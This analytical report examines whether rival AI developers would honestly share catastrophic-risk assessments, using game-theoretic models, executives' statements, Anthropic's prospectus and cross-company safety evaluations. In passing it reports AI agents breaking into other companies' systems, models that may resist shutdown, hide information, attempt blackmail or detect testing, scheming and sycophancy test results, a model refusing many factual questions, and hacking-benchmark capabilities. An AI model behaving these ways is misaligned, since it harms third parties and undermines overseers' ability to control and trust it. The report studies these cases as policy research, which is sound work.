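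Experts with opposite biases do help, because one can credibly correct the other. Suppose the true risk is 4%, the follower claims 7%, and the leader, which wants the pool's figure to be one point below the true risk, replies that it is 4%. If the risk were 7%, the leader would want a figure of 6% and would prefer 7% to 4%, so its objection is believable. A reply of 5.5% would not be, because the leader would prefer 5.5% to 7% even if the risk were 7%.

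In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan found that two experts with opposing biases can reveal the exact truth over part of the range of possible values, even if neither would reveal anything alone. But two extremists, whose biases are so large that the truth hardly affects what they want, reveal nothing. Consulting two experts also doesn't help if an extremist speaks last. Experts with opposing biases may reveal everything in a longer debate that allows rebuttals.

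AI developers meet these assumptions only partly. The leader and a follower have opposite interests in a single release, but the follower knows much less about the leader's model than the leader does. The other members can only estimate each company's bias. A close follower that wants the release held whatever the risk is also an extremist, so the pool's members should hear from it first and then let the leader answer.

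Opposed interests also help less when the pool is only deciding whether to hold back a release. If the follower claims the risk is 7% and the leader replies that it is 1%, the pool cannot infer much, because a leader with a cutoff of 8% would want the release at either level of risk. Debate should be more useful when the pool chooses the length of a delay or the strength of the safeguards, because a leader could then object to excessive demands while still wanting some delay or safeguards.

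### Why competing firms lie to each other

Krishna and Morgan's experts advise someone who is not their competitor, but members of a pool would report to their rivals. Ziv (1993) studied whether two competing firms would tell each other the truth about their costs. As *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly* explains, each firm in Ziv's model has a constant cost per unit that only it knows and chooses how much to produce, and the price falls linearly as total output rises. Ziv proved that firms in this setting will always send misleading information if they can.

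For example, suppose the price is $100 minus the number of units sold, and each firm's cost is $40 per unit. If both know this, each makes 20 units, the price is $60, and each earns $400. If the first firm convinces the second that its cost is only $10, the second expects it to produce more and cuts its own production to 10 units. The first then makes 25 units, sells them at $65 and earns $625. A firm whose cost really is $10 also wants its rival to know it. Since firms would claim a low cost whether or not they had one, a rival learns nothing from the claim.

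Ziv's solution is to make firms give up money to send particular messages. The amounts can be set so that honest reporting is the most profitable choice, even though nobody can verify the messages. The benefits of sharing exceed this cost only in some cases. Ziv also notes that firms cannot easily write contracts to punish false reports, because such contracts may violate antitrust law, a problem AI developers share.

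A developer that warns about a rival's release is in much the same position as Ziv's firms. Whether or not it is worried, it gains if the rival believes the warning and slows down. But a catastrophe could hurt all developers, and Ziv's firms face no such common danger. A false warning that made every member pause would also reduce the sender's own sales, so Ziv's result is much more relevant to decisions about one company than about the whole industry.

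Firms that can't lie about what they know may still withhold it. *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing* (Li, 1985) assumes that any information firms share is accurate. In its model, firms reveal everything about unknowns specific to each firm, such as its own costs, but nothing about an unknown that affects them all. If this carried over to AI, developers might share the weaknesses of their own safeguards but withhold what they had learned about the danger of a whole class of models, even though a pool deciding on a general pause would need that information most.

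Reciprocity may overcome that silence. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, studied firms that learn what others know about demand only if they share what they know themselves. If their total costs rise steeply enough with output, sharing leaves all the firms better off and none wants to withdraw. Kolt and colleagues' reporting proposal has the same rule. The rule gives companies a reason to join but does not make their reports true. Kirby assumes that the shared information is genuine.

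Repeated dealings and a dislike of lying should restrain misreporting somewhat. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to the agreed pace partly because a rival would eventually discover secret racing and race in response. But a false risk estimate may never be discovered. If each release actually carries a 5% risk and a developer reports 1%, there is a 36% chance that 20 releases pass without a catastrophe. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a penalty for departing from the truth, which could represent a guilty conscience. Senders still exaggerate, but receivers learn more when the penalty is higher.

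### When investors and regulators are also listening

Developers' statements about risk reach people outside the pool. Investors reward news of low risk because it suggests sales will continue and lawsuits are unlikely. News of high risk may deter new competitors or lead to licences that keep them out, but it may also bring rules that hurt the developer. If the rules would hurt it, investors and regulators both give the developer a reason to report low risk. The two audiences create conflicting incentives only if the developer expects to gain from the rules or from deterring competitors.

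*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses what happens when one sender speaks to two receivers who react differently. Suppose a developer knows whether its risk is low or high. A reputation for low risk is worth $5 billion with investors, whether its risk is low or high. A reputation for high risk leads to licences that deter newcomers. This is worth $3 billion if the developer's risk is low and $7 billion if it is high, because a high-risk developer has already built the safeguards that a licence would require.

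If the developer speaks to investors alone, it always says "low", and if it speaks to regulators alone, it always says "high", so neither audience learns anything. If both hear the same statement, the developer does $2 billion better by telling the truth than by lying, whether its risk is low or high, so it tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because the presence of each audience makes the developer honest with the other.

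The opposing incentives balance in this way only when their relative strength changes with the truth. The developer would always say "low" if the licences were worth $3 billion in both cases, and always "high" if they were worth $7 billion in both. Two audiences with opposite reactions therefore don't guarantee honesty. Both audiences also have to hear the same statement, but Wei and colleagues noted that AI companies are often less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

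Publishing the reports can also give otherwise honest developers a reason to lie. Suppose a developer in a confidential pool gains $1 billion if the others correctly understand its risk, because they can then help it choose suitable safeguards. It therefore reports honestly. If the pool publishes the reports and a reputation for low risk is again worth $5 billion with investors, a developer with a high risk gains $5 billion by saying "low" and loses the $1 billion, which leaves it $4 billion better off. Whether a pool should publish its reports depends on who else would react to them and how strongly.

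Darrough and Stoughton's *Financial Disclosure Policy in an Entry Game* (1990) models a firm that can stay silent but cannot lie. Good news about the market raises the firm's share price but attracts a competitor, while bad news does the opposite. If the competitor would enter unless it heard bad news, a firm with bad news discloses it to keep the competitor out. The competitor can then infer good news from silence, so it learns the truth either way. If entry is so expensive that the competitor would stay out without any news, a firm with bad news has no reason to lower its share price by disclosing it. A firm with good news may also stay silent to avoid attracting the competitor.

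Applied to AI, this suggests that developers would disclose more about models that newcomers can copy cheaply than about frontier models, which cost far more to build. The threat of entry would then encourage disclosure least for the models that probably carry the highest catastrophic risk. However, the news in Darrough and Stoughton's model is about profits. News of high risk might not deter a competitor that also took it as a sign of a very capable and valuable model.

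### Private warnings in a race

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that a race between AI developers can delay action because it makes warnings look manipulative. Even strong evidence of imminent danger will not lead to collective action if rivals suspect that the sender has inflated it. In the model, two competing laboratories each have a private early warning system. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

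The paper's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis means a system stays in its old state after the conditions that produced it have changed. The laboratories fear losing their position in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling warnings fail to produce coordinated safety action. Suppose each laboratory would start the project at a risk of 2% if it expected the other to join in, but only at 10% if it expected the other to keep racing. If both expect a race, neither starts the project even after evidence raises their estimates from 1% to 6%.

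The second result concerns selective disclosure, in which a laboratory shares only some of its evidence to make a warning look more severe. This can undermine trust in all the evidence the laboratories share. A simple example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose a dangerous model fails half of the tests in a set and a safe model fails 10% of them. If a laboratory ran only two tests and the model failed both, that result is 25 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one. A rival that initially thought there was a 5% chance that the model was dangerous should raise that estimate to 57%.

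If the laboratory might have run 20 tests and shown the rival only two that failed, the evidence is much weaker. A safe model would fail at least two of the 20 about 61% of the time, and a dangerous one almost always would, so the rival should raise its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only to about 8%. A laboratory that really did run just two tests would face the same suspicion unless it could prove that it ran no others. Registering tests in advance, as researchers now do with drug trials, would let the rival distinguish a laboratory that ran two tests from one that ran 20 and showed two.

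The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival receiving it can almost verify the evidence itself. A close follower with a similar AI system could soon repeat the tests, while a distant follower would have to take the leader's word. But the close follower probably gains less from an early warning. The paper also uses the model to assess whether current early warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by manipulating them. It then offers a simplified procedure for scoring warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming (a structured argument that an AI system will not secretly pursue its own goals).

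If rivals can't verify a developer's evidence, the developer could support its warning with a visible sacrifice. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies this approach for states, using models from the theory of war. In its scenario, a state about to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI wants to convince another state that it would not abuse that advantage, so that the other does not attack first. The paper considers signals including tying one's hands, which leaves the state worse off if it breaks its promise, and sunk costs, which are sacrifices the state bears whatever it does later.

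A developer in a pool could make its warning about everyone's releases more credible by delaying its own. Suppose a successful warning would earn it $1 billion in market share and prevent a catastrophe that would cost it $40 billion. The warning is worth $4.2 billion to a developer that believes the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and $1.4 billion to one that believes it is 1%. If the delay costs $2 billion, only the first developer will send the warning. The signal would fail if the delay cost little, for instance because the model was not ready anyway.

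Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race. Tan argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot," would raise developers' estimates of the harm from a catastrophe without changing their reason to go first. The disaster could even speed them up if each thought its own system safer than its rival's, because the "saviour premium" grows with the expected harm. Tan expects a warning shot to help only if it leads to liability rules or other changes in what the winner gains.

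*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that choose when to stop racing, each with some belief about whether its rival is rational. When firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At an intermediate level of trust, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

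Faster monitoring does not always help in this model. At intermediate trust, a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. If both firms wait, neither stops early. Stopping becomes stable again only when monitoring is fast enough that a firm gains little by continuing after its rival has stopped. A pool that gave its members somewhat better information about one another could therefore make an early pause harder to reach, even if it made their reports more believable.

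## Whether race position and business model predict what developers say about risk

Developers do not yet pool their risk assessments, but they have talked about catastrophic risk in public for years, and each motive for misreporting predicts which companies would sound alarmed. If companies warn to bring about regulation that keeps competitors out, leaders would warn and challengers would dismiss the danger. If they warn to catch up, companies that are behind would call for pauses and stop calling for them once they lead. If they mainly want to protect their own releases, every company would play down the danger of its next model, whatever it says about AI in general. A chip seller would play down the danger altogether, because it profits from every company's training runs.

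Public statements are only a rough guide to what a company would report in a pooled assessment. A chief executive speaks to customers, investors, regulators and staff at once, usually about the whole technology rather than one release. A statement that suits a company may also be sincere, so comparing companies can show whether statements correlate with interests, but not whether anyone claimed a risk they didn't believe in.

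### Who backed a slower pace

In September 2026 Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed common limits for companies in democratic countries, followed by agreements with authoritarian governments.

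The limits could be checkpoints. In an example that Financial Express summarises, a company whose model could escape common security measures would have to show that escape was unlikely before developing the model further.

Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right and reposted his own warning from 2023. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also endorsed the idea, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. None of them named a model they would delay. Vice President Vance said the companies' requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", and David Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down on their own.

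| Company | Position and business in late 2026 | Stated view of the danger | Stated view of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At or near the lead. Earns nearly all its revenue from AI | Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | Wants laws to slow the frontier, but rejects a full pause |
| OpenAI | At or near the lead. Earns its revenue from AI | Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity in 2015, but in 2023 he did not expect extinction | Altman backed a slower pace in September 2026 |
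| Google | At or near the lead. Also earns money from advertising and cloud computing | Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in 2023 that humanity could lose control of AI | Hassabis backed a slower pace in September 2026 |
| Meta | Follower. Earns its money from advertising | Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, but wrote of new safety concerns in 2025 | His 2025 essay asked for care over open releases, not a slower pace |
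| xAI | Follower. Its owner also rents computers to Anthropic | Musk has warned of human extinction for more than a decade | Signed the 2023 pause letter and backed Amodei in 2026 |
| Nvidia | Sells chips to nearly every developer | Jensen Huang said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology | Said in 2023 that no AI should learn without a human involved, but opposes limits on chip exports |

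The moat prediction fits this table fairly well. The three companies at the front warn of danger and want a slower pace, and Meta has mostly been dismissive. But Musk, whose company is behind, has warned of danger for longer than any of them. The catch-up prediction explains Musk's position but not Meta's, and doesn't explain why the leaders want to slow down. Nvidia behaves as one would expect of a chip seller, although the table relies on statements its chief executive made three years earlier.

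The moat prediction fits the evidence less well if it includes the other established companies that could most easily afford regulation. At the end of 2024, Musk was the only head of one of the largest technology companies who said explicitly that AI could end humanity. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018, and Andy Jassy, who succeeded him at Amazon, did not mention extinction in his April 2024 letter to shareholders. If warnings about extinction were mainly a way for rich companies to burden smaller ones, more of these executives should have made them. They might, however, have been content to let others give the warnings and to benefit from any regulation that followed.

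In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties only on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill is a poor test of the moat prediction because it would have burdened the established companies and spared most small ones. The three companies' opposition fits a wish to protect their own releases.

"Leader" is also a hard label to apply. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as winning the race. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and then regained the best model with Claude Opus 5.5. In November Google claimed first place on an index of coding agents. Amodei's stated view of the danger did not shift with these changes.

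### When one company changes its position

Companies differ in their founders, staff and culture as well as in their interests. A change in one company's race position is better evidence because its founders, staff and culture mostly stay the same.

Musk's signature on the pause letter is the clearest match for the catch-up motive. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk had incorporated X.AI in Nevada about two weeks earlier and announced the company that July. A six-month pause would have kept OpenAI from training a more powerful model but would hardly have delayed a company that had no model.

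But Musk had been warning about AI for years, and many other signatories were academics with no company to protect. He may have believed the letter and also seen that it served his interests. A person who expects a catastrophe might even start a rival company because he trusts himself more than the leader, which is Tan's "saviour premium". Musk's signature shows that he supported a pause when he had little to lose from one, but not how great he thought the risk was.

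By 2026 Musk's interests were more mixed. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI business under contracts that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Those sales could give Musk a reason to oppose a slowdown that reduced Anthropic's need for computing. But most of Anthropic's computing contracts can't be cancelled, and if these are among them, he would lose little of the money in a slowdown. His support for Amodei therefore fits the interests of a developer who is behind in the race and may have a guaranteed customer, but it also fits the view he has held since about 2014.

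OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. In May 2023, when it had the most capable model, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability. In May 2025, with several rivals close behind, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In September 2026, he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on superintelligence that rely on standards agreed between companies and give government no specific role, according to Diario TI.

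The first two positions match what OpenAI's interests would predict. OpenAI was the clear leader in 2023, so licences would have protected it, but by 2025 the race was close and waiting for approval would have hurt it. Politics had also changed, since the administration that took office in January 2025 was much less friendly to regulation. Altman's 2026 support for a slowdown has at least three possible explanations. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, so a pause could have helped OpenAI catch up. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, which could have changed Altman's mind about the danger. Rules agreed between companies would also leave OpenAI more control than a licensing agency would.

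Altman's stated view of the danger also softened. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay on the future of AI he named only disruption to jobs as a downside. This change came as OpenAI gained investors and products, as the release-protection motive predicts. It may also have come because early chatbots were easier to control than he had feared.

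Meta's case bears more on business model than on race position. In July 2024, when Meta was giving away its Llama models, Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them. He also said Meta could afford to release them because its business did not depend on selling access to AI. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. In 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights.

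Each of Zuckerberg's arguments about safety supported what Meta was doing or about to do. He could have changed his mind before Meta changed its strategy, since the essay came months before Muse Spark. But outsiders do not know when Meta decided to keep its next model closed. More capable models are also more dangerous to release openly, so an impartial person could have changed their view in the same way. Meta's case suggests that safety arguments tend to follow strategy, but it does not show that Zuckerberg disbelieved either argument.

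Anthropic did the reverse of what the catch-up motive predicts, which is that a trailing company will use alarm to hold back the leader. In March 2023 it had only just released its first Claude model and was well behind OpenAI, so it could have gained from a pause on the leader. But Amodei did not sign the letter, and he now writes that the proposal "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He called for a slower pace only once Anthropic was at or near the front. That sequence does fit a leader's wish to keep its place, however, and Amodei wrote his explanation of 2023 three years afterwards.

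### What Anthropic gave up by waiting

Delaying a model is a bigger sacrifice for a developer than making a statement in favour of slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

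Anthropic also put off the general release of some frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It was moving more than 100 people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and had already moved dozens of them, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff may use it for safety work but not to improve the next model. Smaller research projects continued during the training delay.

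Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The commercial cost could also be large, since more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. But the older models keep selling in the meantime, so the delay only postpones the next model's income.

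Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. OpenAI rated its new GPT-6.2 Astra as high-risk for self-improvement at about the time of Amodei's announcement. Hassabis's support in September had therefore not visibly slowed Google's releases by late November, and a developer that held back alone lost ground to at least one that had agreed with it.

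Other evidence makes the sacrifice look smaller. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reported a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, a year with six idle weeks would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Some of the work Anthropic did in that time also serves its business. Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and the company's most valuable asset is now better protected against theft.

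Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though a one-day rise can have many causes. The company had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut 11 days earlier, so the delay could not reduce what it collected from that sale. If shareholders reward restraint, a delay is weaker evidence that a company is alarmed, because a less worried company could also profit from delaying. Outsiders also can't easily rule out that the next model would have been late anyway.

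Critics disagreed about what the delay meant. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that regulation of companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let the leaders write the rules and shut others out. He also thought Amodei had not explained who would restrain the regulator. But Amodei's November proposal still exempts small companies.

The newsletter thezvi made almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic was still racing towards superintelligence and that its idea of responsible practice was far too weak. It agreed that Anthropic sometimes, though not always, makes short-term sacrifices for safety. Karpf had argued in September that Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf also thought that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic.

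Amodei asks Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successor, while Anthropic's own period is 14 days. A company that believed in the longer period but feared losing to its rivals would behave this way, as would one that wanted credit for caution while giving up little. Diario TI also reports that an Anthropic draft bill, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei's November essay would let states go further than Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that Anthropic's lobbying seeks much lighter oversight than Amodei's essays do.

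Other costly acts support the same conclusion as the delay. In February 2025 Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons, while Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. The tests were reassuring and the model went on sale, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic gave up more in its dispute with the Pentagon, when it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using them. The dispute shows that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, but that principle was about how its models are used and was not a forecast of catastrophe.

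OpenAI made a similar sacrifice in September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety tests, the Los Angeles Times reports. This counts against the prediction that every company plays down the risks of its own next model, at least when the problem is serious enough. But a model that ignores its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait.

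Google's conduct fits the prediction better. Its Gemini model broke into three companies during a security test in May. Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares in the United States has to describe the risks to its business in a prospectus. It can face lawsuits if it misleads investors, which gives it a reason to be accurate. Investors would also rather hear that risks are low, so comparing the prospectus with Amodei's essays shows whether Anthropic describes the risks differently to investors.

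Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, has an unusually long risk section. It fills 93 of 335 pages, or about 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The risk section in the filing from SpaceX, which also develops AI, fills about 38 of 277 pages, or 14%. Length alone proves little, because lawyers add warnings to protect a company from lawsuits. An expert on share offerings said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

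Anthropic told investors that its models might resist being shut down, hide information or do something resembling blackmail. It conceded that models may recognise when researchers are testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also warned that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less careful rivals, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

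The prospectus's central warning is weaker than Amodei's own statements. Anthropic writes, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), that people inside and outside the company fear that advanced AI "could" pose catastrophic or existential risks without appropriate safeguards. It does not say that the company shares their view, and none of the press accounts reports a probability from the filing. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the warning alongside Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of disaster.

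The newsletter thezvi reads Anthropic as playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. It also interprets the business plan as a bet on using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the bet fails. Five weeks later, Amodei said it would be dangerous and ill-advised for any company to pursue full self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic intends to keep humans involved, but investors heard mainly about the competitive need, while the public heard mainly about the danger.

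The difference fits the earlier argument that developers soften a warning when investors are listening, but it doesn't prove an understatement. Amodei's figure concerns the whole future of AI, while a prospectus has to describe risks to one company's shares. Lawyers also avoid numbers they can't defend in court. In his November essay for the public, Amodei rejected the idea of a fixed probability and said that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

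Warnings may even attract buyers. Boston 25 News describes AI's enormous risk and potential as, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point, because the company seeks business customers that want a careful supplier. A long list of dangers can therefore be legal protection, advertising and honest disclosure at once. Safety spending would be harder to fake than warnings, but Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the draft prospectus gave no figure for it. Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July.

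### Other explanations for the pattern

Founders' worries about AI before they started their companies, such as those behind Amodei's 2016 work on AI safety and Altman's 2015 warning, may explain which business models they chose. People who expected AI to be both powerful and dangerous were more likely to start companies devoted to building it carefully. If so, specialised AI companies would sound more worried than advertising companies even if everyone stated their views honestly.

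Hiring strengthens this effect. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. These employees keep the company worried, and they might leave if it stopped warning about risk. A chief executive who needs them has a business reason to sound alarmed, separate from any wish to slow down rivals. Reporters who know the company tend to think the concern is real. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it", though a reporter's impression is weak evidence of what a company would do in a confidential vote.

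Events could also have changed developers' views at the same time. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The chief executives who backed a slower pace in September did so within weeks of these disclosures, despite their different positions in the race. The incidents are a simpler explanation for this shared shift than motives that depend on race position, although they also gave the companies a shared reason to fear regulation and lawsuits.

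Six companies are too few to separate these explanations by counting how many companies fit each one. Suppose each company warned of the danger or dismissed it with equal probability. A theory that predicts every company's position would have an 11% chance (7/64) of being right about at least five of the six. With three independent theories, there is about a 29% chance that at least one would do that well. The real theories overlap, but an analyst who can also choose which company to call the leader and which year's statement to count has many more chances to find a match.

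After allowing for this, business model seems to predict what developers say about risk better than race position does. Companies that sell mainly AI have warned more than chip sellers and advertising companies have, though their founders' beliefs could explain much of the difference. Race position doesn't predict Anthropic's or Musk's statements well over time. It predicts policy preferences better, since OpenAI's views on licensing and Musk's support for the 2023 pause both suited their positions in the race. Members of a pool should therefore be more suspicious of a developer's preference for or against a hold than of its general view that AI is dangerous.

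These statements barely test the prediction that matters most to a pool, that a company will judge a rival's model more harshly than its own. Amodei came close to such a comparison in September, when he described Anthropic's security incidents as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. That description favored Anthropic, but it was probably also true, because OpenAI's incident involved a large swarm of agents acting together. An outsider would need the records of both incidents to tell whether he had slanted the comparison.

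## What outside checks show about developers' own risk assessments

In a few cases, outsiders have been able to compare a developer's claim about a danger with a measurement or with later events. The facts should usually turn out worse than the claims if developers tend to understate risk, and milder if they tend to overstate it.

These comparisons can show that a developer's assessment was wrong, but they rarely show that the developer lied, because an outside test measures the model and not what the developer privately believed. Many public statements also give only a rating such as "low" or "critical", sometimes an openly precautionary one, so there is no probability to check.

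The cases that become public are a biased sample too. An accident may expose an underestimate of risk, but usually nothing happens to expose an overestimate. If developers make 50 underestimates and 50 overestimates, and outsiders learn of 20 underestimates and 5 overestimates, underestimates will seem four times as common. Developers also decide which reviewers to admit and what those reviewers can publish, which may hide some of the worst cases.

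### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, which came close to the way rivals would have to judge each other in a pool. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could run its tests, and compared the results with those of its own models. Both published their findings on 27 August.

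In Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved at least as well as Claude overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users commit serious crimes. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with users), and Claude Opus 4 was one of the two models most likely to encourage a user's delusions. The detailed results were less favorable to OpenAI than the summary, because they put o4-mini among the models that did worse than Claude on many measures.

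OpenAI (2025) also reported mixed results. Claude was the best at following its developer's instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them, but it was easier to trick into breaking its safety rules than o3 or o4-mini were. In tests of factual accuracy, it refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided mistakes but made it less useful. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 did best in the tests for scheming.

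Neither company was clearly harsher on its rival than on itself. OpenAI took one test from attempts to exploit weaknesses in its own models, which gave Claude an advantage. It also reported that Claude did about as well as o3 in one scenario after allowing for the automatic grader's mistakes. Anthropic used a Claude model to score the conversations, which could have favoured Claude, but the scorer rarely had information about which company's model it was scoring.

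These results look very different from the head-to-head drug trials, which nearly always favoured the sponsor's product. But OpenAI and Anthropic had less at stake than the drug companies, because the models were already on sale, so no release depended on the findings. They also exchanged results before publication, and each knew that its own models were the subject of the other's forthcoming report. A pool that judged one company's release at a time would lack that restraint. Both companies stressed that they had tested behaviour in artificial situations and had not estimated how likely real harm was.

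The two companies do not seem to have repeated the exercise. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot. METR made the judgements itself, so the pilot does not show how rivals would treat each other.

### Whether developers exaggerated their models' hacking skills

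If a company exaggerates a model's powers to advertise it, outside testers should find the model less capable than the company claims. Hacking is one of the easier dangers to test, because testers can give a model a task on a simulated network and see whether it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a large improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

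With only ten attempts, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had network access, but AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

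A rival's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reached a similar level within weeks. AISI measured success rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete the network attack. A warning that Mythos Preview was dangerous would therefore have been justified, but a claim that it was uniquely dangerous would soon have been out of date. OpenAI was well placed to check such a warning because it had a comparable model.

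AISI itself had expected slower progress. In February it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models did significantly better than that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

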